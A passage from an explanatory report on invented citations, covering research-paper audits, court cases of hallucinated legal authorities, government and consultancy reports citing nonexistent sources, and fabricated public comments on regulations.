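| *Lancet* audit | Biomedicine | Identifier does not fit and title has no match | Filters it out case by case | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security | Work is untraceable, or real with wrong details | Includes it | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology | No such work, or at least two details wrong | Includes some | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |
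| Denny and colleagues | Computing education | Details are provably false | Removes it by hand | 2.3% of papers, main conference, 2026 |

Some audits count invented references and others count the papers that contain them, and the two methods give very different percentages. If 0.39 percent of references are invented and each paper has 30 references, up to about 11 percent of papers contain at least one invented reference.

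The rules matter even more, as the two audits of PubMed Central show. The *Lancet* team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, or roughly 0.013 percent of references, since they checked an average of about 39 per paper. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for August 2025, 0.27 percent, is about twenty times higher. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out the references where inventions are probably most common. The higher figure includes them but depends on a baseline that nobody can check reference by reference. The true rate is probably between the two, and I know of no audit that narrows the range.

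Checking only titles misses some invented references. Of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 attached false authors to a real title, so a title search would not have caught them. Strict matching can flag real references as invented. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, could not match 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on AI, but 78.5 percent of those failures came from software misreading the PDF. Only 48 citations, or 0.9 percent of the total, resembled no known work. İlter found no rise over 16 months, which is unsurprising because most of the failures were reading errors. The publisher's own records can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to fit, and the most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the database had garbled a reference that was correct in the printed paper.

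The audits' results agree much more on whether invented references are increasing than on how common they are. Every multi-year count that removes most reading errors shows a marked rise by 2025. In the Netherlands, the share of articles with invented references has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

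### Why reviewers miss them

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, recruiting them through social media and by email, and received 94 usable answers. Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed. Among all respondents, 41.5 percent admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited papers suggested by a tool without reading them. Most respondents, 86 of the 94, said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations.

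The sample is too small and self-selected to give reliable percentages, and people tend to understate their bad habits. But the answers suggest that invented sources can go unnoticed because reviewers leave it to authors to check references, and many authors trust whatever tool produced the entry.

More conscientious reviewers would catch only some of the errors. A paper in these fields often has 30 to 50 references, and checking them all takes time that reviewers mostly spend on the methods and results. Sakai and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious references among genuine ones. They think only a reader who knows the cited topic well is likely to notice them.

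### How an invention spreads

Later stages of publication remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, compared them with their journal versions, and found that 85.3 percent of the apparently invented references remained. Some of these may be real but obscure works, which authors had no reason to remove. Moderators at arXiv, who screen for other problems, reject a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, but an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references still get through.

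Google Scholar extracts the references from public papers. If a reference matches no document, the service may create an entry labeled as a citation only. This is useful for an old book that exists only in print, but an invented article can get an entry too. The entry has no link to a text, but it has a title, authors and a growing citation count. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* how such entries can then spread to library catalogs and reference managers, where they look like ordinary records. Zhao and colleagues found that references known only from other papers' reference lists have become much more common since 2024.

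Tay argues that "ghost references" are an old human problem that language models have made worse. His example is a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, credited to two scholars who had written on related subjects. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay suspects that somebody misremembered a title or merged two papers into one, and that others copied the mistake. He concedes that the citing papers come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong.

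The audit by Xu and colleagues gives firmer support because it found faulty references at a steady rate from 2020 onward. Xu and colleagues also found people copying references from one another. Sixteen papers cited a well-known AI article called "AugMix" under the same wrong title, which apparently came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Readers could still find the article because it is real, but references to an invented article can spread in the same way.

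Tay also wrote that there was still no good data on how much language models had added to the problem. Later audits supply some, but their results depend on what they count. The count for the conference papers includes ordinary mistakes, and the older error rate was already more than half the 2025 rate. The *Lancet* audit was designed to exclude such mistakes, and it found a rate in early 2026 more than twelve times that of 2023. Human error, which caused the problem before ChatGPT, does not explain such a rapid increase.

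Language models that search the web can also repeat sources invented elsewhere. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the fake paper with 43 citations, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page that merely cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake. Tay considers tools that search only curated indexes safer, because two such indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, do not seem to create entries for works they cannot match.

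Zhao and colleagues warn of a second route, in which future models learn invented references from their training text. Tay doubts this because he thinks each one appears too rarely for a model to memorize. The test of 26 models on biomedical references supports him so far, since the models seldom reproduced invented references already in print.

The scholars named in an invented reference are often the people best placed to spot it. Zhao and colleagues found that identifiable researchers named in invented references had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable real ones. But these scholars may never hear about the false citation. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah Richardson learned a paper had cited a non-existent work of hers only because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to tell her.

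## What do court cases show about invented authorities?

Courts have left the fullest record of how invented sources get into arguments and what people do once somebody notices, because courts publish many of their decisions and the people involved have reason to check citations. A lawyer who shows that the other side's authorities (the statutes and earlier decisions cited for an argument) do not exist may win the point, and the judge has good reason to read an authority before relying on it. Journal reviewers, by contrast, gain little by looking up a reference.

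Mata v. Avianca, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023, made the problem famous. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, gives the details. Lawyers for a man suing the airline over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two of the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith more on what they did after the challenge than on the original mistake.

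### What the database counts

Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case qualifies if a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to count every false citation.

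Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the list in October, when it had 2,184 entries. The United States accounted for 1,492 of them, partly because its court records are easier to search. In 885 of the American cases the person at fault had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Courts or regulators imposed a professional sanction in only 116 of those 587, and some entries record nothing worse than a warning. The total is therefore larger than the number of punished lawyers, though people sometimes confuse the two.

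British figures are much smaller. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one case, which did not concern a citation, a police officer had uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The barrister Matthew Lee's longer-running list, described in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 entries in October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

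Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases of invented authorities, "all things considered". American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year, so he may well be right about the known ones. Lee thinks the known ones could be a small fraction of the total, because many lower courts never publish their decisions.

### Four failures by professionals

Most people in these databases had no legal training, so the cases involving well-staffed institutions are more useful for understanding how invented authorities get past people whose job is to check them.

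The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior CPS prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, and that two judges had called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Earlier in the year the CPS had admitted citing nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS called this an "isolated incident" and blamed it on a human failure to verify. The Law Gazette adds that a junior barrister had repeated the two false citations in a second document. The CPS still won the case, as the judge dismissed the appeals.

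Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading law firms, apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for an emergency motion with fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. The firm had policies and training on AI. Its lawyers had not followed the policies, and a second review had also failed, according to Mukunda's *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (2026). Lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. The motion had asked for ex parte relief, Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports. A judge can grant such relief before hearing the other side, and so without the usual check by an opponent.

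Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer in North Carolina, told a judge that he had accidentally overwritten a draft, "felt panicked" and had AI rewrite it. He then filed the result thinking he had reviewed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that Renfer had knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations, and it criticized his lack of candor. It stopped at a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally. In November the Justice Department's ethics office published anonymized findings against two department lawyers. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026) explains that one set of findings matches Renfer's case. The office called those violations knowing and intentional. The other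 lawyer had uploaded protected documents to a public AI program but had not fabricated anything.

The fourth case involves an advocacy group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns for tighter regulation of the internet. Its lawyers represented a woman suing Nevada brothels. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, is openly hostile to the group but quotes the judge's order at length. A local lawyer had drafted a motion with AI, and one of the brothels pointed out the errors. NCOSE's lawyers dismissed the complaint as quibbling, then filed an amended motion about a month after a further notice of misquotations. The passages Masnick quotes describe one case in the amended motion that did not exist and one real case that did not address the point, though his headline refers to more fake cases. Both were cited for the motion's central argument,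 that a contract obtained by a threat is void from the start. The client's new local lawyer later conceded that he could find no Nevada law supporting it. The judge ordered NCOSE and the first local lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees.

Of the cases in these accounts, only Renfer's produced a finding of intent. But a judge can order a lawyer to explain an error, and deception after the error is discovered is often easier to prove than deception in the original filing. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who noticed false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, but replaced all but 90 days with probation.

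### When nobody knows where a fake came from

On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had not checked the citations well enough, but she could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that no generative AI "was used to write" that part of it. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, and did not need to, because lawyers must verify their authorities whatever tool they use.

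Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) found that a commercial tracker had listed Smith among 48 documented AI incidents. It was listed even though the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that do not determine where a false citation came from. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved.

The Nebraska Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar problem in March, in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the opposing party blamed AI for numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. The court called the brief "potentially AI-generated" and threw out the appeal, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). The lawyer admitted in April that he had used AI, and the court suspended him, according to Jimenez (2026), in *Nebraska Supreme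 Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief*. There is no such admission in Smith, and it would be wrong to infer from *Prososki* that AI was used there too.

In the English case R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey, the judge also could not conclude that AI was to blame for five fictitious cases in a pleading. He still referred the lawyers to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs, the New Law Journal (2025) reports.

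A sincere denial can also be mistaken. Someone who copies a citation from a search page may not realize that a language model wrote the answer, and the CPS's junior barrister apparently took two false citations from a colleague's document. The denial in Smith, as quoted, covers the writing of the passage but not how anyone found the cases. It therefore does not rule out that a search tool supplied them, though nothing in the published account suggests that one did. Ordinary human error is also possible.

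Charlotin's data has the same uncertainty. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Many of these cases probably did involve AI, since a complete fictitious decision with a docket number and quotations is hard to produce by accident. But they are weaker evidence about particular products, and a few may not involve AI at all.

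### Do sanctions deter?

After Mata, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

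Those numbers don't measure how fast the underlying errors grew. The number of recorded cases depends on how many people draft filings with AI, how often they leave in an invention, how often somebody catches it, and whether the decision reaches the database. If three times as many people use AI and each is half as likely to leave in a fake, the number of filings with fakes still rises by half. Detection has almost certainly improved too. Charlotin began collecting cases only in 2025, so he had to find the earlier ones afterward, while readers now send him new ones. Opposing lawyers have also learned that checking citations can pay. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

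The quarterly count has since begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth. Late entries will shrink this drop. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. Court rulings also come weeks or months after the filings they concern, so the third-quarter figure partly reflects filings made in the spring.

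Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. That fits the test on Thai law, in which the strongest current models almost never cited a nonexistent provision. Sanctions may have helped, but the timing provides little evidence that they did, because penalties were already well publicized during the steep rise in 2025. Judges might also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them, which would lower the count even if filings hadn't changed.

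Penalties are usually modest. Among the 158 American cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar amount above $1, the median was $3,000, including fee awards, and the largest was $110,204.38. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. But Renfer's citations went unchecked even though he risked losing his position, which he did lose, and NCOSE's went unchecked even though its lawyers had a detailed warning from their opponent. When a lawyer believes a fake citation is real, the threat of a penalty can work only by making that lawyer check it.

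The threat of punishment is even weaker for people without lawyers, because they have no license to lose and judges tend to be lenient with them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) covers at least 13 New York cases from the previous year, six of them involving people who represented themselves, and found that judges were not imposing big fines on non-lawyers. People who represent themselves make up about 59 percent of the American entries, so even a very effective professional penalty would not affect most of the recorded cases.

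Sanctions seem better suited to encouraging honesty after a fabrication is discovered than to preventing fabrication. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. To measure whether sanctions reduce fabrication, researchers would have to compare strict courts with lenient ones and track how many filers use AI. They can't do this with the database alone because it has no figure for AI use.

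### What a consultation lacks

Opponents caught the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell, NCOSE and Prososki cases. A public consultation may have rival submissions, but nobody has to send them to the other side or wait for a reply. A rival who spends a day exposing a false study normally cannot recover the cost.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candor, which means they must not mislead it and must correct their own false statements. In England, a breach can lead to consequences ranging from a public admonition to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, as the High Court explained in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Experts who give sworn declarations have a comparable duty, as in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Most people who write policy briefs and public comments have no duty this specific.

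The signature on a court filing identifies someone who is responsible for it. In the NCOSE case, the local lawyer accepted the blame, but the judge refused to hold him solely responsible because six NCOSE lawyers were on the case and some were supposed to check his citations. A think tank's report may list several authors, a consultant's report may list none, and a department that publishes either can blame the supplier. If an advocacy group submitted the same two citations to a consultation, it would ordinarily face no hearing about who had checked them and would not have to pay the costs of the people who discovered the problem.

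## Which policy documents have relied on sources that do not exist?

Policy documents rarely face an opponent with a reason to check their citations, but a set of American grant rules did in the summer of 2026, because organizations that had lost money sued the federal government. According to the court papers in Hennepin County v. Department of Health and Human Services, a government department supported a new requirement with studies that nobody could find.

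### Seven citations for a new requirement

Since 2010, Congress has funded local programs to reduce teenage pregnancy. By law, three-quarters of the grant money goes to copying programs that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, and a quarter to developing and testing new ones. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications on new terms. Programs would have to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS canceled nearly all the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two nonprofit organizations sued in July.

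The notices cited seven articles. According to the plaintiffs' brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), two of these did not exist. Three more named a real author but gave the wrong journal and a title that only resembled that of an article the author had published elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that the real articles did not support HHS either, in which case correcting the titles and journals would not have been enough. HHS had cited one of the three for a claim about how adolescents make decisions about sex, but the nearest real article analyzed sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. It had cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article compared fertility-awareness methods of family planning.

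This account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but the other side had a chance to answer it. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that the government did not defend the citations. The government's lawyers argued that the emergency timetable made it impossible to discuss the merits fully.

### What the judge decided

Judge Christopher Cooper assessed the policy under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. It allows a court to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) lists four ways for an agency to fail this test:

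- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence in front of it.
- It reached a result so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

The agency's decision only has to be reasonable, and the agency must have explained it reasonably at the time. The judge may not ask whether another policy would be better, and reasons the agency's lawyers think of later do not count. An agency that changes a policy must also show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons and consider the people who relied on the old policy.

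The citations take up part of one paragraph in a 61-page opinion. Cooper raised them while discussing body literacy, where the department's case was already weak. HHS had written that the country had almost no standards for teaching the subject, and the plaintiffs had presented evidence that no existing program centered on it, which would mean there was no proven program to copy. Cooper also faulted HHS for leaving key terms undefined, for requiring abstinence education without addressing evidence that it does not work when taught alone, and for barely acknowledging how much it had changed the program. He would probably have ruled the same way if the notices had cited nothing. HealthDay (2026) opens its report with the apparently fake studies, which makes them seem more decisive than they were.

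An invented source can still matter under this test, because it leaves a claim without the evidence the agency cited for it. But the law also requires judges to consider whether an error did any harm, so one false footnote in an otherwise well-supported rule might make no difference.

Cooper's only comment on AI was that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI, name a product or order the department to explain how it had drafted the notices. The plaintiffs argued that AI had likely caused the mistakes. Cooper did not need to settle the point, because a decision without evidence fails the test regardless of what produced the footnotes. HealthDay reported that HHS did not answer a request for comment from The Washington Post.

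The ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without it, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor them. In August, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until Cooper makes a final ruling, but still allowed the department to invite applications under its earlier criteria. Cooper did not restore the canceled grants, because only the Court of Federal Claims may have power over disputes about government contracts, and judges have not settled whether these grants count as contracts. He also cautioned that his conclusions might change, since he had reached them quickly and without the department's full records.

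The injunction blocked the policy, but with less than a week left in the fiscal year, HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million that Congress had provided, according to a letter from 92 lawmakers described in NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026) reports that in October Hennepin County's lawyers alleged that the government had illegally awarded program funds, out of public view and unusually quickly, to a contractor linked to President Trump.

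### Official reports that nobody can take to court

Cooper could review the grant notices because they determined who was eligible for money. A report that only describes a problem and recommends action usually has no legal effect for anyone to challenge, so reporters and attentive readers find its errors, if anyone does.

The table covers the main cases that have been exposed, including two pieces of advocacy. "Admitted" means that the people responsible said they used AI. "Found" means that someone else established AI use from physical or digital traces. "Suspected" means that the errors look like a language model's, but no other evidence confirms that AI was used. Even an admission does not prove that AI produced every faulty reference in a document.

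| Document | What was wrong | AI use | What happened to the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS grant notices, United States, 2026 | 5 of 7 citations | Suspected | A judge blocked the policy for now |
| *Make Our Children Healthy Again*, United States, 2025 | At least 7 citations | Found in some footnotes | Some claims weakened, overall message kept |
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia, 2025 | Invented references and a court quotation | Admitted | Recommendations kept |
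| Deloitte's health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | At least 4 invented papers | Admitted | Recommendations kept |
| Education plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | At least 15 untraceable sources | Suspected | Department promised corrections to references |
| ENISA threat report, European Union, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes | Suspected | Revised version corrected some links |
| World Bank obesity report, 2025 | 14 of 148 academic references | Suspected | Report withdrawn for review |
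| Academics' Senate submission, Australia, 2023 | False allegations against companies | Admitted | Allegations withdrawn, case for reform kept |
| Climate paper crediting Grok 3, 2025 | Disputed but real sources | Admitted, and advertised | Authors kept their conclusion |

HHS had faced a similar problem in May 2025, when a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published *Make Our Children Healthy Again*, an assessment of childhood disease. A week later, the news site NOTUS found seven faulty citations. Four cited papers that do not exist and three misrepresented real ones, according to Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the commission had listed as an author of a paper on mental health, said the lapse made her worry about the report's rigor, according to The New York Times' *White House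 Health Report Included Fake Citations* (2025).

The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to HHS, which did not reply to PolitiFact. But George recounts that The Washington Post found dozens of footnotes with a marker that ChatGPT can leave in links. That is good evidence that somebody copied references from ChatGPT, but it does not show who did, whether ChatGPT also wrote the text, or whether it supplied the four invented papers.

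The commission replaced the invented sources and weakened some of the claims that had relied on them. The original text put anxiety symptoms at 20 to 25 percent of adolescents and depressive symptoms at 15 to 20 percent. The new source, a 2024 report from the health research organization KFF, supports those estimates, with figures of 21 and 17 percent. The original also claimed that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases. The doctor falsely named as the source called this an overgeneralization of his research, and the new version mentions overprescription without a number. The original linked drug advertising to inappropriate requests from parents for antidepressants. The revised version says only that advertising is believed to encourage use, and cites a study of data from 1994 to 2001.

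Replacing sources in this way would not have helped HHS in Hennepin, because only its original reasons counted. The publisher of a report, however, is free to look for evidence after reaching a conclusion.

Deloitte's review of the Australian system that penalizes welfare recipients for missing appointments and other obligations prompted the same concern. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book the colleague had never written. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the government published a corrected version, which had 127 references instead of 141. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the firm did not publicly say that the model had caused the errors. Deloitte refunded the last installment of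 its fee, and some government contracts now require consultants to disclose AI use.

The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge noticed that Deloitte had replaced some single invented references with several real ones, and suspected that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. He may be right, but the recommendations could still be sound, because a review of a computer system can rest mostly on interviews and technical records. Checking this would require tracing each recommendation back to its evidence, which takes far more work than replacing footnotes.

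Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to address shortages of health workers. In November 2025, The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited at least four papers that did not exist. Here too, the firm stood by its recommendations. It said that it had used AI for a small number of research citations but not to write the report, and that it was correcting the citations.

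Earlier, in September 2025, the broadcaster CBC reported that it could not trace at least 15 sources cited in the province's ten-year education plan, which recommended teaching students about the ethics of AI. One was *Schoolyard Games*, a nonexistent film attributed to Canada's National Film Board. The same reference appears as a made-up example in a University of Victoria citation guide. A language model could have learned it from training text, or a person could have left a template in the bibliography. The education department acknowledged a small number of possible errors and promised to correct the online version.

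ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also issued a corrected report. According to George, outside researchers found that 26 of the report's 492 footnotes, about 5 percent, were incorrect. Some of those references were apparently AI-generated, but others may have been ordinary errors, so there may be fewer than 26 invented sources. George mentions changes to links but none to the agency's conclusions.

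The World Bank went further and took down its report on obesity in South Asia. Muhammad Azam, a sports scientist in Lahore, knew that some of the cited publications were suspect and looked more closely. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes a check of 148 academic references, 14 of which were to papers that do not exist. The reviewers also checked 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14. Those failures are weaker evidence, because such documents often disappear from websites. The Bank promised to republish the report with a note on any corrections. The report's four authors did not directly answer questions about how the references got there, and nobody has established that they used AI.

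Documents about AI itself, including South Africa's draft policy and a KPMG report, have had similar trouble.

### False allegations and a machine as lead author

Whereas the official reports above present themselves as neutral, James Guthrie and his fellow accounting academics openly argued for tighter regulation in their 2023 submission to an Australian Senate inquiry into consulting firms. Their submission included false allegations that came from Bard. It accused KPMG of involvement in a wage theft scandal at the retailer 7-Eleven that supposedly led several KPMG partners to resign, but the KPMG scandal had not happened. It also alleged that the liquidators of Probuild, a failed building company, were suing Deloitte over its audits, but Deloitte had never audited Probuild.

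The firms discovered the falsehoods because they were the ones accused, and they complained to the Senate. Guthrie took sole responsibility for using Bard. The academics withdrew the allegations but maintained that their broader arguments for reform still held. The firms have been involved in real scandals, so the case for regulation did not depend on the invented ones. But the false allegations were more damaging than a false footnote, because the academics accused named companies of specific wrongdoing. Parliamentary privilege generally protects evidence to a Senate inquiry from defamation suits, so the firms had little recourse beyond a complaint.

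The climate paper differs from the other cases because its authors publicized their use of AI. *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* appeared in March 2025 in the small journal *Science of Climate Change*. It lists Grok 3, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author, ahead of four people, including Willie Soon, a longtime critic of mainstream climate science. It argues that natural causes explain recent warming better than human emissions do. The press release credited Grok 3 with writing the entire manuscript under the guidance of its human co-authors.

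The news agency AFP asked outside experts about the paper in April 2025. They objected that it recycled discredited arguments and relied on disputed papers, some by Soon himself, but they did not allege that any of its sources were invented. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes called the use of AI a ploy to make an old argument look new. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates research misconduct, pointed out that Soon and his coauthors had published their data but not their prompts, so nobody could tell how they had steered the model. A chatbot given selected papers and told to reassess a hypothesis can produce the conclusion its users want, and naming the chatbot as lead author makes that conclusion look independent.

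This paper would have passed a check that its sources exist. It also fully disclosed its use of AI, while most of the official reports had no such disclosure. A reader would have needed to know the climate literature to see what was wrong.

### Why these cases cannot show how common the problem is

People outside the institution who had a reason to look found nearly all of these errors. Rudge recognized a colleague's name, Azam suspect publications, and the consulting firms accusations against themselves. The American reports affected contentious policies that many people wanted to discredit. A technical paper on drainage standards attracts few such readers, so an invented reference in it could go unnoticed for years.

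Documents with many false references are also easier to catch. A reader who checked ten of the World Bank report's 148 academic references at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 14 invented papers. *Make Our Children Healthy Again* had 522 scientific footnotes, according to HealthDay. If the four invented papers that NOTUS found were the only ones, and each appeared in one footnote, the chance would be under 8 percent. Exposed cases therefore probably include too many of the worst documents and too few with only one or two invented references, the number in most affected research papers.

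The cases also come largely from countries where reporters can read the documents and have the time to check them. Journalists now know to check the footnotes in government reports, so a rise in the number of cases could reflect more checking as well as more fabrication.

To estimate how often policy documents cite invented sources, researchers would also need to know how many documents cite none. The figures from Murat and colleagues imply that about 1.3 million policy documents cite scholarship, and researchers can infer almost nothing about a collection of that size from a handful of scandals. The large audits of invented references cover journals, conferences and preprints. Their rates may not apply to government reports, which go through different kinds of review and cite many web pages and internal documents.

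A better estimate would start with a random sample of policy documents from before and after late 2022. Researchers could search for every cited work and subtract the earlier rate of untraceable references from the later one, as Zhao and colleagues did for scientific papers. They would need to check archived copies, because an agency that quietly corrects its website also removes the evidence. They would also need to read a subsample of the real sources, because a title search would miss claims that the cited source doesn't support, like the one for which HHS cited a study of adults.

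## Can public support be fabricated too?

A brief that cites invented studies usually has a real author, but some consultations have received comments submitted under made-up names or the names of real people who did not write them. Such comments mislead officials about how many people care about a proposal and which side they are on.

### What the number of comments can show

Officials pay attention to the number of comments because writing one takes effort. Somebody who spends half an hour on a letter about water heaters probably cares about the subject, and other people probably agree but didn't write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, said in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that the system relies on this effort. If AI reduces the effort to zero, he said, a mayor can no longer tell what matters to the public.

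Officials also tend to take letters more seriously when they all differ, because it looks as though many people thought about the issue separately, whereas ten thousand identical letters show that an organization found ten thousand people willing to click a button. A language model can produce that variety at almost no cost.

Even genuine comments are a poor guide to majority opinion, because people who expect to lose money are more likely to write and organized groups are better at reaching them. American law accounts for this by requiring federal agencies to answer significant points but not to count comments. A federal appeals court wrote in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987) that rulemaking is not a democratic process in which the majority of commenters wins. An agency may infer from a large number of letters that a proposal is controversial, or that it would hurt people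 the agency had overlooked, but it still needs reasons that don't depend on how many letters it received. Elected officials on a local board have more freedom to consider what their constituents will accept, so fake letters can probably do more harm there.

### Nearly 18 million fake comments

The largest known case of fabricated public support did not involve a language model. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

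A group funded by broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all of them instead attached the comments to names and addresses they already had. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student opposed to repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names.

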